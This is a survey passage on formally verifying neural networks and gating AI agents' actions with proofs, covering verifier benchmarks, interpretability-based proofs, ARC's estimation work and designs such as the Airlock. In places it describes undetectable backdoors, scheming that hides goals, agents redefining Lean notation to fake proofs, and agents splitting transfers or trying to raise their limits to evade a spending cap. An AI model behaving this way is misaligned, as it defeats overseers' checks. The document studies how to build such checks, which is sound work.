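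Researchers can prove properties of parts of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, but not of the whole network. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied simplified networks used to interpret a language model's layers. They proved limits on how far each one could differ from the layer it imitates when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. They got some results for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. But they had to estimate the set of inputs to each layer by running sample sentences, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

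Researchers hope to join proofs about separate blocks of layers by showing that every possible output of one block lies within the region verified for the next. In one example from GPT-2's seventh layer, the verified region was about five times too small for this.

Methods that work on small networks can fail almost completely on GPT-2. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports attempts to certify how attention in GPT-2's first layer responds to small changes. Interval bounds certified 8.5% of cases and CROWN 0.2%, while a method designed for attention did much better. That method could also follow the changes through the whole first layer and certify some cases in the second, even in a GPT-2 model about three times as large.

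A better verifier can't prove a property that is false. GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed in 21% of cases when Ladner and Althoff replaced one earlier word with a synonym. In other cases, nobody knows whether the property is true. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) examines language models with only two narrow layers. With ordinary training, the method could certify nothing against synonym swaps, and the share of texts on which the models were both correct and robust could have been anywhere from 0% to about 50%.

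In the competition's only language problems, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only a smaller classifier that takes this list as input. One classifier detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The region is a box containing the lists for many rephrasings of a question. In 662 of 1,080 cases, the verifier found a point in the box that the classifier got wrong, though that point may not correspond to any real sentence. A successful proof doesn't show that a new rephrasing would fall inside the box.

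### Training a network so that proofs are easier

*Certified training* makes a network easier to verify. It reduces the network's error on each example, as ordinary training does, and also the largest error that interval bounds allow anywhere in a region around the example. This pushes the network towards weights for which the bounds are tight.

The usual measure is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained with recent methods. The image sets are CIFAR-10, which has small photos in 10 classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, ran on 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

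| Images | Largest change to each colour value | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
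| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Networks with these guarantees are much less accurate than ordinary networks, which classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 correctly. The unsettled cases also make the networks difficult to compare. In the first two rows, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide network could be more robust if most of its unsettled cases are robust. The wide network's certified accuracy is lower partly because it is harder to verify.

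*Randomised smoothing* works with a network of any size because it only requires running the network, without analysing its internals. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put it into its standard form in 2019. To classify an image, one adds random noise to many copies of it, runs the network on each, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

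If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is about 0.58.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that this method certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of ordinary photos, for changes of up to 0.5. That is much higher than the figures in the table, but the guarantee is different. A change of 0.5 could alter one colour value by half its range, but spread evenly over a photo's 150,528 values, it would move each by only a third of a step out of 255. The guarantee is also statistical, because p is estimated from a sample, typically of 100,000 noisy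 copies, and the certificate for an image has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. It applies only to the vote, not to a single run of the network.

### One run, one bound or a complete proof

The table compares the work each method needs, measured in ordinary runs of the network. The figures are rough because GPUs do much of this work in parallel.

| Method | Work for one region | What it establishes |
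|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | The output for one input |
| Interval bounds | About 2 | A sound bound for the region, often useless |
| CROWN | Up to about 1 for each neuron | A tighter sound bound |
| Randomised smoothing | About 100,000 | A bound for the vote, with 99.9% confidence |
| Branch and bound | At least one bound computation for each piece | A proof or a counterexample, if there is enough time |

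Interval bounds take about as much computation as two runs of the network because the verifier calculates a lower and an upper value for each neuron. CROWN takes more because it has to work backwards to the input from each neuron in the middle of the network to get tight bounds on that neuron. It also needs a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured almost 27 gigabytes when bounding 2,048 regions at once for a network whose main layer takes up 4 gigabytes.

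The number of pieces usually determines how long a complete proof takes. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP* lists results for 40 properties of a drone controller. α,β-CROWN needed 142 million pieces, or about 3.6 million per property. A newer method, Clip-and-Verify, proved the same properties with 5.3 million pieces in total, but the listed time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds, presumably because each piece took more work.

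A GPU can run one of the image classifiers with certified training in about a millisecond. The 1,000-second limit for proving that one answer is stable around one photo is therefore about a million times as long as a single run. If a gatekeeper required such a proof for every image a robot saw, the robot would spend nearly all its time waiting. Interval bounds would be fast enough, but only if the designers had trained the network to work well with them, which would make it less accurate.

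A complete proof is more worthwhile when the region it covers contains every input the network will encounter, because one check before the system goes into use can then cover every later run, as with the packet filters. The ACAS Xu properties come closer to meeting this condition, since each covers a whole class of encounters between two aircraft.

### Certificates that a network learns

Proofs about single outputs don't show that a controller is safe over time, because many individually harmless commands can together cause a crash. To prove safety over time, engineers use a second network called a *neural certificate*. If the certificate satisfies certain conditions everywhere in a region, the whole system is safe there. Engineers train the certificate, then use a verifier to check the conditions.

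The oldest kind of certificate is a *Lyapunov function*, which shows that a system settles at its target. It assigns each state x a number V(x), which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and which must fall at every step. Suppose x is a drone's distance above or below the right height, and the controller halves it at each step. The two-neuron network from earlier, V(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x), is then a Lyapunov function, because V also halves at each step. To check that V falls, one joins the controller, the world model and V into a single network whose output is the change in V, and uses a verifier to prove that the output is negative.

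A *barrier function* B shows that a system never enters an unsafe state. It is at most 0 in every starting state and above 0 in every unsafe state. The verifier has to prove that whenever B is at most 0, it is still at most 0 after the next step, which makes "B is at most 0" an invariant. For the surgical arm, B could be −p, because the tool is inside the zone when p is at least 0.

A *supermartingale* does the same for systems that involve chance, such as a drone in gusty wind. It is never negative, its average value after the next step is never higher than its current value, and it is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is therefore at most the supermartingale's starting value. If that value is below 0.0001, the system meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 in the original plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

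Ammann regards neural certificates as a promising way to verify systems such as power grids, because a certificate takes much less computation to check than to find. If the check fails, the verifier returns a state where a required condition fails, and engineers can use that state to train a better certificate. One set of problems in the 2026 competition contains certificates, some of them fine-tuned after initial training, for control tasks with two to six state variables. The best verifiers proved six certificates correct and found counterexamples to the other six.

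The drone controller in the first table is a recent example of verification with a Lyapunov function, V. The drone moves in a vertical plane, and six numbers describe its state. Each property covers the states where V lies between two values, which excludes the target, where V can't fall any further. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of the 80 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12, taking less than half a minute per property. PyRAT, which came third overall, found eight of the counterexamples but completed no proofs.

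The world model in this example is itself a small network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so the proofs may not hold for a real drone.

The method also becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows. If a verifier has to divide each variable's range into ten parts, six variables give a million pieces and 20 variables give 10²⁰. Splitting on neurons instead can avoid some of this growth, but a power grid has thousands of variables. Checking a neural certificate is a neural network verification problem, so it can take exponential time.

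### Why nobody can prove that a language model is honest

One reason is size. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, about 3,200 times as many as GPT-2, and verifiers can't yet handle even GPT-2 as a whole. Their success with VGG-16 doesn't extend to claims about honesty, which would have to cover every conversation and not just small changes to one photo. A later section discusses whether knowing a network's internals can shorten proofs.

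Computer arithmetic causes a second problem. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer does the addition first and 1 if it does the subtraction first. A property that holds for the exact network can therefore fail for the one that runs, and the verifier's own calculations may also contain rounding errors. PyRAT allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The competition's organisers have chosen one version of one program as the reference for checking counterexamples, and they don't penalise a counterexample that misses by 0.0001 or less. They acknowledge that borderline cases may come out differently on other software. Language models often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which makes rounding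 errors much larger.

Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can give it a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

Even a verifier with unlimited computing power would need a specification of the property to prove. Robustness can be specified by comparing a network's outputs on similar inputs, but honesty depends on whether a model says what it believes. The sentence "the bridge is safe" could be honest from one model and a lie from another, so no list of permitted outputs can define honesty. A definition would have to specify how the model's billions of internal numbers represent its beliefs and what each sentence means, and nobody knows how to write either as a formula. A later section covers a wider criticism of formal guarantees for AI by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic.

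## Can understanding how a network works make proofs about it shorter?

General-purpose verifiers work through a network's sums and ReLUs without using any knowledge of what the network has learned to do. *Mechanistic interpretability* studies how a trained network computes its answers, and a proof that uses its findings might skip most of the cases that a general-purpose verifier has to examine.

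In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation a proof can save by using knowledge of how the network works. They sought a lower limit on a network's accuracy across all possible inputs, whereas most verifiers prove that an answer is stable around one input.

### The largest of four numbers

The experiment used 151 small transformers, each trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has a single attention layer and about 8,300 parameters. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to try them all. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. A record of one network's runs on every input is a proof of its exact accuracy, known as the brute-force proof.

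To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks do the task. Attention gives each of the four numbers a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one lower. For the input 12, 50, 7, 49, the 50 gets about 77% of the weight and the 49 gets nearly all the rest. Another part of the network copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so 50 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers and a direct connection from the last number to the output have little effect.

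One proof uses the fact that the output is close to a weighted average. In the example, the 12 and the 7 might both pull the answer away from 50. Two copies of whichever number pulls harder would move the answer at least as far as one of each. So if the network is right for 12, 50, 12, 49, for 7, 50, 7, 49 and for a few similar inputs, it must also be right for 12, 50, 7, 49. The proof only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers, so the work scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴. For inputs of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 10³⁶ runs, while the work for this "cubic" proof would still scale with 64³.

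Some proofs are shorter still because they avoid looking at three numbers together. For example, the attention weights depend almost entirely on the size of the number being weighted and barely on the last number in the input. A list of 64 values can therefore replace a 64 × 64 table, as long as the proof allows for the largest error that leaving out the other values could cause.

Each proof has two parts: a theorem that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this design, and the result of that calculation for one network. People had to write the theorem, but they could reuse it for all 151 networks. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies of this kind and tested the approach on 604 more networks that read lists of other lengths. The table gives averages for the 151 networks.

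| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attention table | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, with attention and the direct connection both simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. It takes more computation than running the network once, but it covers all 16.8 million inputs. The next faster proof reduces computation by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points.

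Gross and colleagues also counted the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour if a proof's assumptions about its structure are right. Brute force leaves about a billion, because the network scores each of 64 possible answers on every input. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter proofs leave 4,000 to 8,000. Shorter proofs leave less of the behaviour unexplained, so they rely on more understanding of the network. Among proofs of the same length, the proved accuracy tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

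A proof of 95% accuracy would not be enough for a rule that an AI must never break. No proof could establish 100% accuracy here, because the average network gets about 13,000 of the inputs wrong.

### Small errors that add up

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because they bound parts of the network separately. Suppose that one part adds 10 points to the right answer's score when the last number is even and nothing when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but a proof that adds the minimum of each part gets 0 + 0 = 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the minimums, which raised the proved accuracy of the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same computation.

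Understanding a network shortens a proof only if we know how the network's parts are related. Whatever an explanation leaves out looks like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst effect that noise could have. Suppose a network contains 10,000 small errors of 0.001 each. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.1, but if they all have the same sign, they add up to 10. When the right answer leads by 1 point and the signs are random, the network will almost always be right, but a proof that has to allow for an error of 10 can't show this.

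Several matrices multiplied together determine the attention weights. When Gross and colleagues simplified the whole product, the error was small. When they simplified each matrix separately, the limit they could prove on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof gave no useful guarantee about accuracy. They call this the problem of compounding structureless errors, and they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, the problem would remain however well people understood the network.

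### Addition and rearrangement

The networks in that experiment had only attention. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one that does most of its work in a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. It adds two numbers a and b on a clock with 59 hours, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. The network represents the numbers as angles. Each neuron then contributes something like one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve, and the exact area is

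∫ relu(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full circle, c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c = a + b, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

A brute-force proof would run the network on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The explanation allows a proof whose length grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. In the main network, the rectangles miss the true area by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency, but Yip and colleagues could only prove upper limits of 48% to 70% on this error. Their limits are loose because some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and they found no efficient way to account for how these errors partly cancel.

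*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) got tighter bounds on a harder task. Its networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs. The checker takes a network and a description of the pattern that each neuron supposedly follows, and builds an idealised network that follows the description exactly. The idealised network is symmetric, so one run establishes its accuracy on every pair. The checker then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised network's.

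Proving a network's accuracy using a description of how it works took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Of the 100 networks trained, 45% got a proved accuracy of at least 95%, but about half got 0%. A false description can lower the proved accuracy but can't raise it above the true accuracy, so the checker would still be sound if an untrusted AI had written the description.

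Wu and colleagues found specific ways in which many of the networks with a result of 0% didn't fit their explanation. They also turned an earlier published explanation of these networks into a proof, and it gave 0% for all of them. The earlier explanation's proponents had tested it by altering parts of a network and observing the effects. When Wu and colleagues ran the same test on a network for which they knew the explanation was wrong, the results still supported the explanation.

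### Trying it on a language model

People had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this and tests it on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. A *crosscoder* is a second network that uses one shared list of features to describe the activity in many layers of the first. In principle, a single procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes.

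The proof goes through the model layer by layer. If the description is off by at most ε after one layer, and the next layer can magnify differences by a factor of up to K, the new limit on the error is

K · ε + the error that the next layer adds.

If each layer could triple an error in its input, an error in the first of ten layers could grow almost 20,000-fold by the last. *BlockCert* (2025), which extracts simplified versions of a transformer's blocks and attaches a certificate to each, combines the blocks' errors in a similar way. The errors add up if no block magnifies differences in its input, but the total grows much faster if the blocks do.

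For the story-writing model, the proof gives a meaningful limit within a single layer but none for the whole model. Much of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron. The researchers trained new crosscoders with a penalty for this overlap, and the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder described the model. They expect other ways of splitting the computation could reduce the error further. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* avoids some of the difficulty by covering only inputs close to a single example.

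### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues, concluded from their results that researchers should aim for something weaker than proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long term, because a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between a network's parts, even those nobody has reason to expect.

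Proving that no pattern exists is often very hard. For example, a whole number can have an even or odd number of prime factors. If the answers for different numbers behave like independent coin tosses, the even and odd counts among the first billion or so numbers should differ by only about 33,000. This estimate takes one line. Proving that the difference always stays roughly this small, relative to how far one counts, is much harder. It follows from the Riemann hypothesis, which went unproved until November 2026.

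ARC calls the reasoning behind such estimates the *presumption of independence*. One assumes that quantities are unrelated until somebody points out a connection, and then revises the estimate. In 2022, Paul Christiano and two colleagues set out to make this precise. One of them, Mark Xu, discussed the work with Filan (2023) and connected it to detecting when something strange is happening inside a network.

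ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a small example. Suppose that an AI's output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this by testing random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ of them. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

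ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it is derived from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all of 100 random inputs, but nothing known about its structure suggests an average other than 0. An estimate based on sampling would be about 1. A mechanistic estimate would stay close to 0, because the tests show the output only for those 100 inputs. This seems unreasonable for an ordinary network, but it matters if a network might behave well on every test and badly elsewhere.

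### Measuring an explanation in bits

ARC measures how good an explanation is by *surprise accounting*, which adds the number of coincidences in the explanation to the surprise that remains after the explanation. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly predicting a fair coin flip.

Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output could be TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

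The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Recording that it is an OR takes 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, so the total falls to about 107 bits.

The bottom half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the top half, with OR in place of AND and the NOTs arranged to match, so the output is "X or not X", which is always TRUE. Checking this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. The best explanation here is also a proof, but ARC doesn't require explanations to be proofs. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash, the best available explanation would probably be that its output looks random.

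ARC also made a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy of the networks that find the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and it comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do.

Even with this looser standard, full explanations exist only for tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC explained a 10-parameter network in about 40 bits and predicted its error rate of one in 13,000 almost exactly. It more or less understands a 32-parameter network. It also worked out what five of the 16 neurons do in a 432-parameter network, but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation. ARC has set this as a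 public challenge.

### Estimates against sampling

The best results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output, over random inputs, of networks with random weights. Their method starts with the statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, instead of running the network. These statistics are averages, variances, correlations between pairs of neurons and, for more accuracy, relations among three or four neurons at a time.

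They compared the mean squared error of this method with that of sampling when both used the same number of arithmetic operations. The networks had 256 neurons in each layer.

| Hidden layers | Result compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger error when the method tracks relations among four neurons |

The method does even better at estimating rare events. Wu and colleagues tested this on four-layer networks, using about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. Sampling with that many runs is less accurate than guessing that the event never happens if the event is rarer than one in 5,695. The new method's typical error stayed below 30% even for events 100 times rarer than that.

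Counting operations makes the method look somewhat more efficient than it is, because a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time in the current software. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed number of layers, the method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. But their proof covers the average over random weights, and the method would probably fail on trained networks because it doesn't track the relations that training creates. An earlier ARC project did beat simple sampling by using networks' internals, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*, but the team then moved to simpler networks to develop the theory.

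### What is lost without a proof

If a single hidden cause triggers all three conditions in ARC's example, the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. Without assuming independence, one can prove only that the probability is at most one in a million. Because a mechanistic estimate can be too low in this way, it is not the sound upper limit on risk that the "guaranteed safe AI" framework requires at level 9. ARC accepts that such an estimate can be badly wrong, but argues that whenever one is, there is some structure that would correct it if pointed out.

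Without proof, the person who receives an explanation may also be unable to check it. The checker for the rearrangement networks could safely accept a description from anyone. ARC's estimators can't check the explanation, so a false one could make a dangerous network look safe. *Competing with sampling* considers requiring explanations that an estimator can verify. In ARC's formulation, the time allowed for an estimate would then have to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible for real networks. It therefore wouldn't be safe to accept these explanations from an untrusted AI, although it would be safe to accept proofs from one.

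ARC's solution is to have a separate, trusted algorithm build the explanation while the network is being trained. ARC hopes this would take no more computation than the training, at most roughly doubling the total. Watching the training matters because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If someone had scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would not reveal how it works.

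Developers would then train the network until its estimated probability of catastrophe was acceptably low. Training could lower the estimate by making the network safer or by exploiting a flaw in the estimation method. ARC therefore wants estimators that stay accurate under such training, but one of its researchers writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate.

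*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises another difficulty with scheming, where an AI hides its real goals until it can act on them. An explanation of why a network performs well can leave out scheming if the scheming doesn't affect performance. The method would have to explain the scheming reliably without also explaining countless other details that don't affect performance. In a 2026 comment on the page, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that most of these questions now had much clearer answers, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

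## Can an agent supply a proof with each action today?

An agent can already prove that an action follows simple rules about records, such as a budget or a list of approved recipients. These proofs are only about the action, so the size of the network that chose it doesn't matter. But in the systems with published measurements, the agent supplies no proof, and the gatekeeper itself determines whether an action is allowed.

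### The travel contract, call by call

Proof-Carrying Contracts (Ciliberto and colleagues, October 2026) is the most complete design in which the agent supplies the proof. In the paper's holiday example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa, but the family can't inspect the agent. Both sides sign a contract, and the agent then works inside a gatekeeper called the Airlock. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee, and it is the agent's only way to act on the outside world.

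The contract requires the following to be true at every moment:

spent ≤ 2000, and passport recipients ⊆ {consulate}, and rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h

Here, money (including fees) counts as spent as soon as the agent commits it. Each tool, such as the hotel-booking tool, comes with a small world model that lists every state a call might lead to, during the call or after it.

When the agent requests a call, the Airlock combines the contract, the tool's model and the records the agent can see into an obligation. Slightly simplified, it is:

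For every state that matches what the agent can see and satisfies the contract, the model allows at least one outcome of the call, and every outcome it allows satisfies the contract.

The agent can't see everything, so the proof has to cover every state the hidden parts might be in. Requiring at least one modelled outcome prevents the agent from using a tool in a situation its model doesn't cover. Without this requirement, a call with no modelled outcomes would pass automatically, because no outcome could break the contract.

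The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. It attaches a one-line Lean proof:

`by intro r; cases r <;> decide`

This makes Lean take any response r, split the proof into one case for each kind of response, and settle each case by calculation. The calculation fails because the Belvedere has no recorded rating, so the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same 5 because the Airlock keeps the first rating.

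The agent next asks about the Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8, and requests a room there for 900 euros with the same one-line proof. This time the obligation is true, because the total would be 900 euros, the rating is high enough, and the booking doesn't send the passport anywhere. Lean confirms each case, the Airlock makes the booking, and the recorded total rises from 0 to 900 euros.

The agent later tries to collect the 300-euro fee while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock rejects this too. Once the agent can prove that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family.

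The Airlock has to write the obligation itself because Lean lets users define their own notation. An agent that wrote the obligation could redefine its notation so that it meant "true", then prove it easily. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have exploited notation this way in a system that accepts Lean proofs.

A proof can also go out of date. Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and prepares two bookings of 700 euros, each with a valid proof that the total would be 1,600. Together they would bring it to 2,300. The Airlock prevents this by accepting only proofs based on records it published after the agent's last call, so once the first booking runs, the agent needs a new proof for the second. Prices and other facts may also change while the agent looks for a proof. The agent therefore states how many of the Airlock's regular update steps its proof allows for, and the proof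 must cover every state those steps could lead to. A longer allowance gives the agent more time but makes the obligation harder to prove.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that, once the contract has started, its conditions hold at every moment until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The proof checker is sound.
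2. Each tool's model covers every state that the records can reach during a call, including changes that other people cause.
3. The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the conditions, and preserves them between the agent's calls.
4. The Airlock runs as specified. For example, it carries out exactly the call that the proof is about, and only once.

None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent. But the second assumption would be hard to satisfy if the agent could reach the family's bank account by another route, because the models would then have to cover everything the agent might do there. The design therefore also isolates the agent from the network, the Airlock's files and all passwords.

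The third assumption affects how people write the contract. Suppose an agent may spend 100 euros on rented computers, and shutting them down takes five minutes. If the contract said only that the bill must not exceed 100 euros, the agent could reach 99 euros with machines still running, and nobody could stop them in time. Ciliberto and colleagues instead use the condition

b + r·h ≤ B,

where b is the bill so far, r is the rate of charge, h is the time needed for a shutdown and B is the budget. With 80 euros spent and machines that charge 2 euros a minute, the left side is 90, which is allowed. A request for more machines that would raise the rate to 5 euros a minute makes it 105, so the agent can't prove the obligation. The money for a shutdown always stays in reserve.

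The theorem so far covers only the records. A second theorem extends it to the world if we also assume that the records still describe the world correctly and that any world fitting compliant records is safe in the sense the parties defined.

For payments, Ciliberto and colleagues show how to meet both. Before each payment, the Airlock writes the maximum amount in a ledger, and only then asks the payment provider for a single-use card with that limit. If the provider never charges more than the limit, then

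money charged ≤ limits issued ≤ amounts in the ledger ≤ budget.

If the Airlock instead recorded each payment when the receipt arrived, the agent could overspend by issuing several cards before any receipt came in. The argument still depends on the provider. If the provider lets charges exceed the limit by a small tolerance, the Airlock must add that tolerance to the amount in the ledger.

Ciliberto and colleagues have checked the theory in Lean, but they haven't reported how well the system works. Their proposed evaluation would measure how long agents take to find proofs, how long the checks take, how many requests expire first and how much useful work gets done. It would also count rejected calls, so that a gatekeeper couldn't score well by rejecting everything. The theorem shows that a bad booking can't get through, but nobody knows how many good ones would until someone runs such a test.

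### Letting the gatekeeper decide

Most other designs use a policy, a fixed set of rules that the gatekeeper applies to each call. Two well-known examples are Progent and CaMeL. Progent limits which tools an agent may use and what arguments it may give them. CaMeL separates planning a task from reading untrusted text and restricts where data from that text may go.

A policy can be stricter than necessary. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a rule that caps each of the three nights at 600 euros. This keeps the family within 2,000 euros, but it forbids one night at 900 euros and two at 500, which would cost only 1,900. With proofs, the agent can divide the money in any way that keeps the total within 2,000 euros.

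But a better rule would do the same by adding the new price to the running total and comparing the result with 2,000, as the payment program in an earlier section did. For the travel contract, this rule and two simple lookups, of the rating and the passport's recipient, accept the same bookings as the proofs do, so the gatekeeper can quickly work out for itself anything the agent's proof would show.

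An agent's proof is useful when the gatekeeper has no quick way to decide whether an action is safe. Suppose an agent wants to run a script that will make thousands of payments, in amounts that depend on the suppliers' replies. By Rice's theorem, no fixed rule can correctly decide for every script whether it stays within a budget. But the agent may know why its own script stays within budget, and can supply the invariant needed to prove it. The gatekeeper could also check each payment as the script makes it, so the proof matters most when checking every step would be too slow, as it was for the packet filters.

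The gatekeeper in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), ignores any reasoning that the agent supplies, although the method's name, "executable proof-constrained actions", suggests that the agent provides a proof. The agent describes its action in a fixed format, and the gatekeeper translates this into a formula that combines the current state, the action and the safety rules. It then gives the formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or shows that there are none. If the solver finds such values, the action goes ahead.

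In the main test, an agent could transfer at most 500 units of money a day and lacked the high privilege level needed to change that limit. Some agents tried to split a large transfer into small ones, and others tried to raise the limit. The solver made the right decision in every run with five language models. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. A language model acting as judge was right in 43% to 100% of runs. Fixed rules were right in 50% of runs with four of the models and 98% with the fifth.

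The fixed rules did badly because they checked each transfer separately. A rule that kept a running total would also have caught the split transfers, so the test doesn't show that a solver is necessary. Wu and colleagues describe their experiments as illustrations, not statistical evidence.

The solver also only needs to find one outcome that satisfies the rules, while the Airlock requires a proof that every possible outcome does. The two are equivalent if the action has only one possible outcome, as Wu and colleagues assume. Suppose, though, that an agent wants to transfer 480 units with a fee that could be anything from 0 to 30. If the formula left the fee open, the solver could set it to 0 and approve the transfer, even though a fee of 30 would break the limit. To cover every fee, the gatekeeper would have to make the solver search for a fee that breaks the limit, and approve the transfer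 only if none exists.

A *shield* blocks unsafe actions, which it identifies by analysing a world model, often before the agent starts work. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Suppose a cart is 5 metres from a wall, moves 2 metres per step, and can change its speed by 1 metre per step each time. If it speeds up to 3, it will be 2 metres from the wall after that step. Even if it then slows as quickly as it can, to 2 and then to 1, it will reach the wall on the next step and crash on the one after. A rule against hitting the wall in the next step would have allowed the cart to speed up. A shield works backwards from the crash, marks every state from which the cart can no longer stop in time, and blocks any action that leads to one.

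Once the analysis is done, the shield can check each action by looking it up. But the analysis has to cover every state in the model, so it becomes much harder as the number of variables grows.

| Design | Who or what works out that an action is allowed | What the gatekeeper does for each action | What acceptance establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
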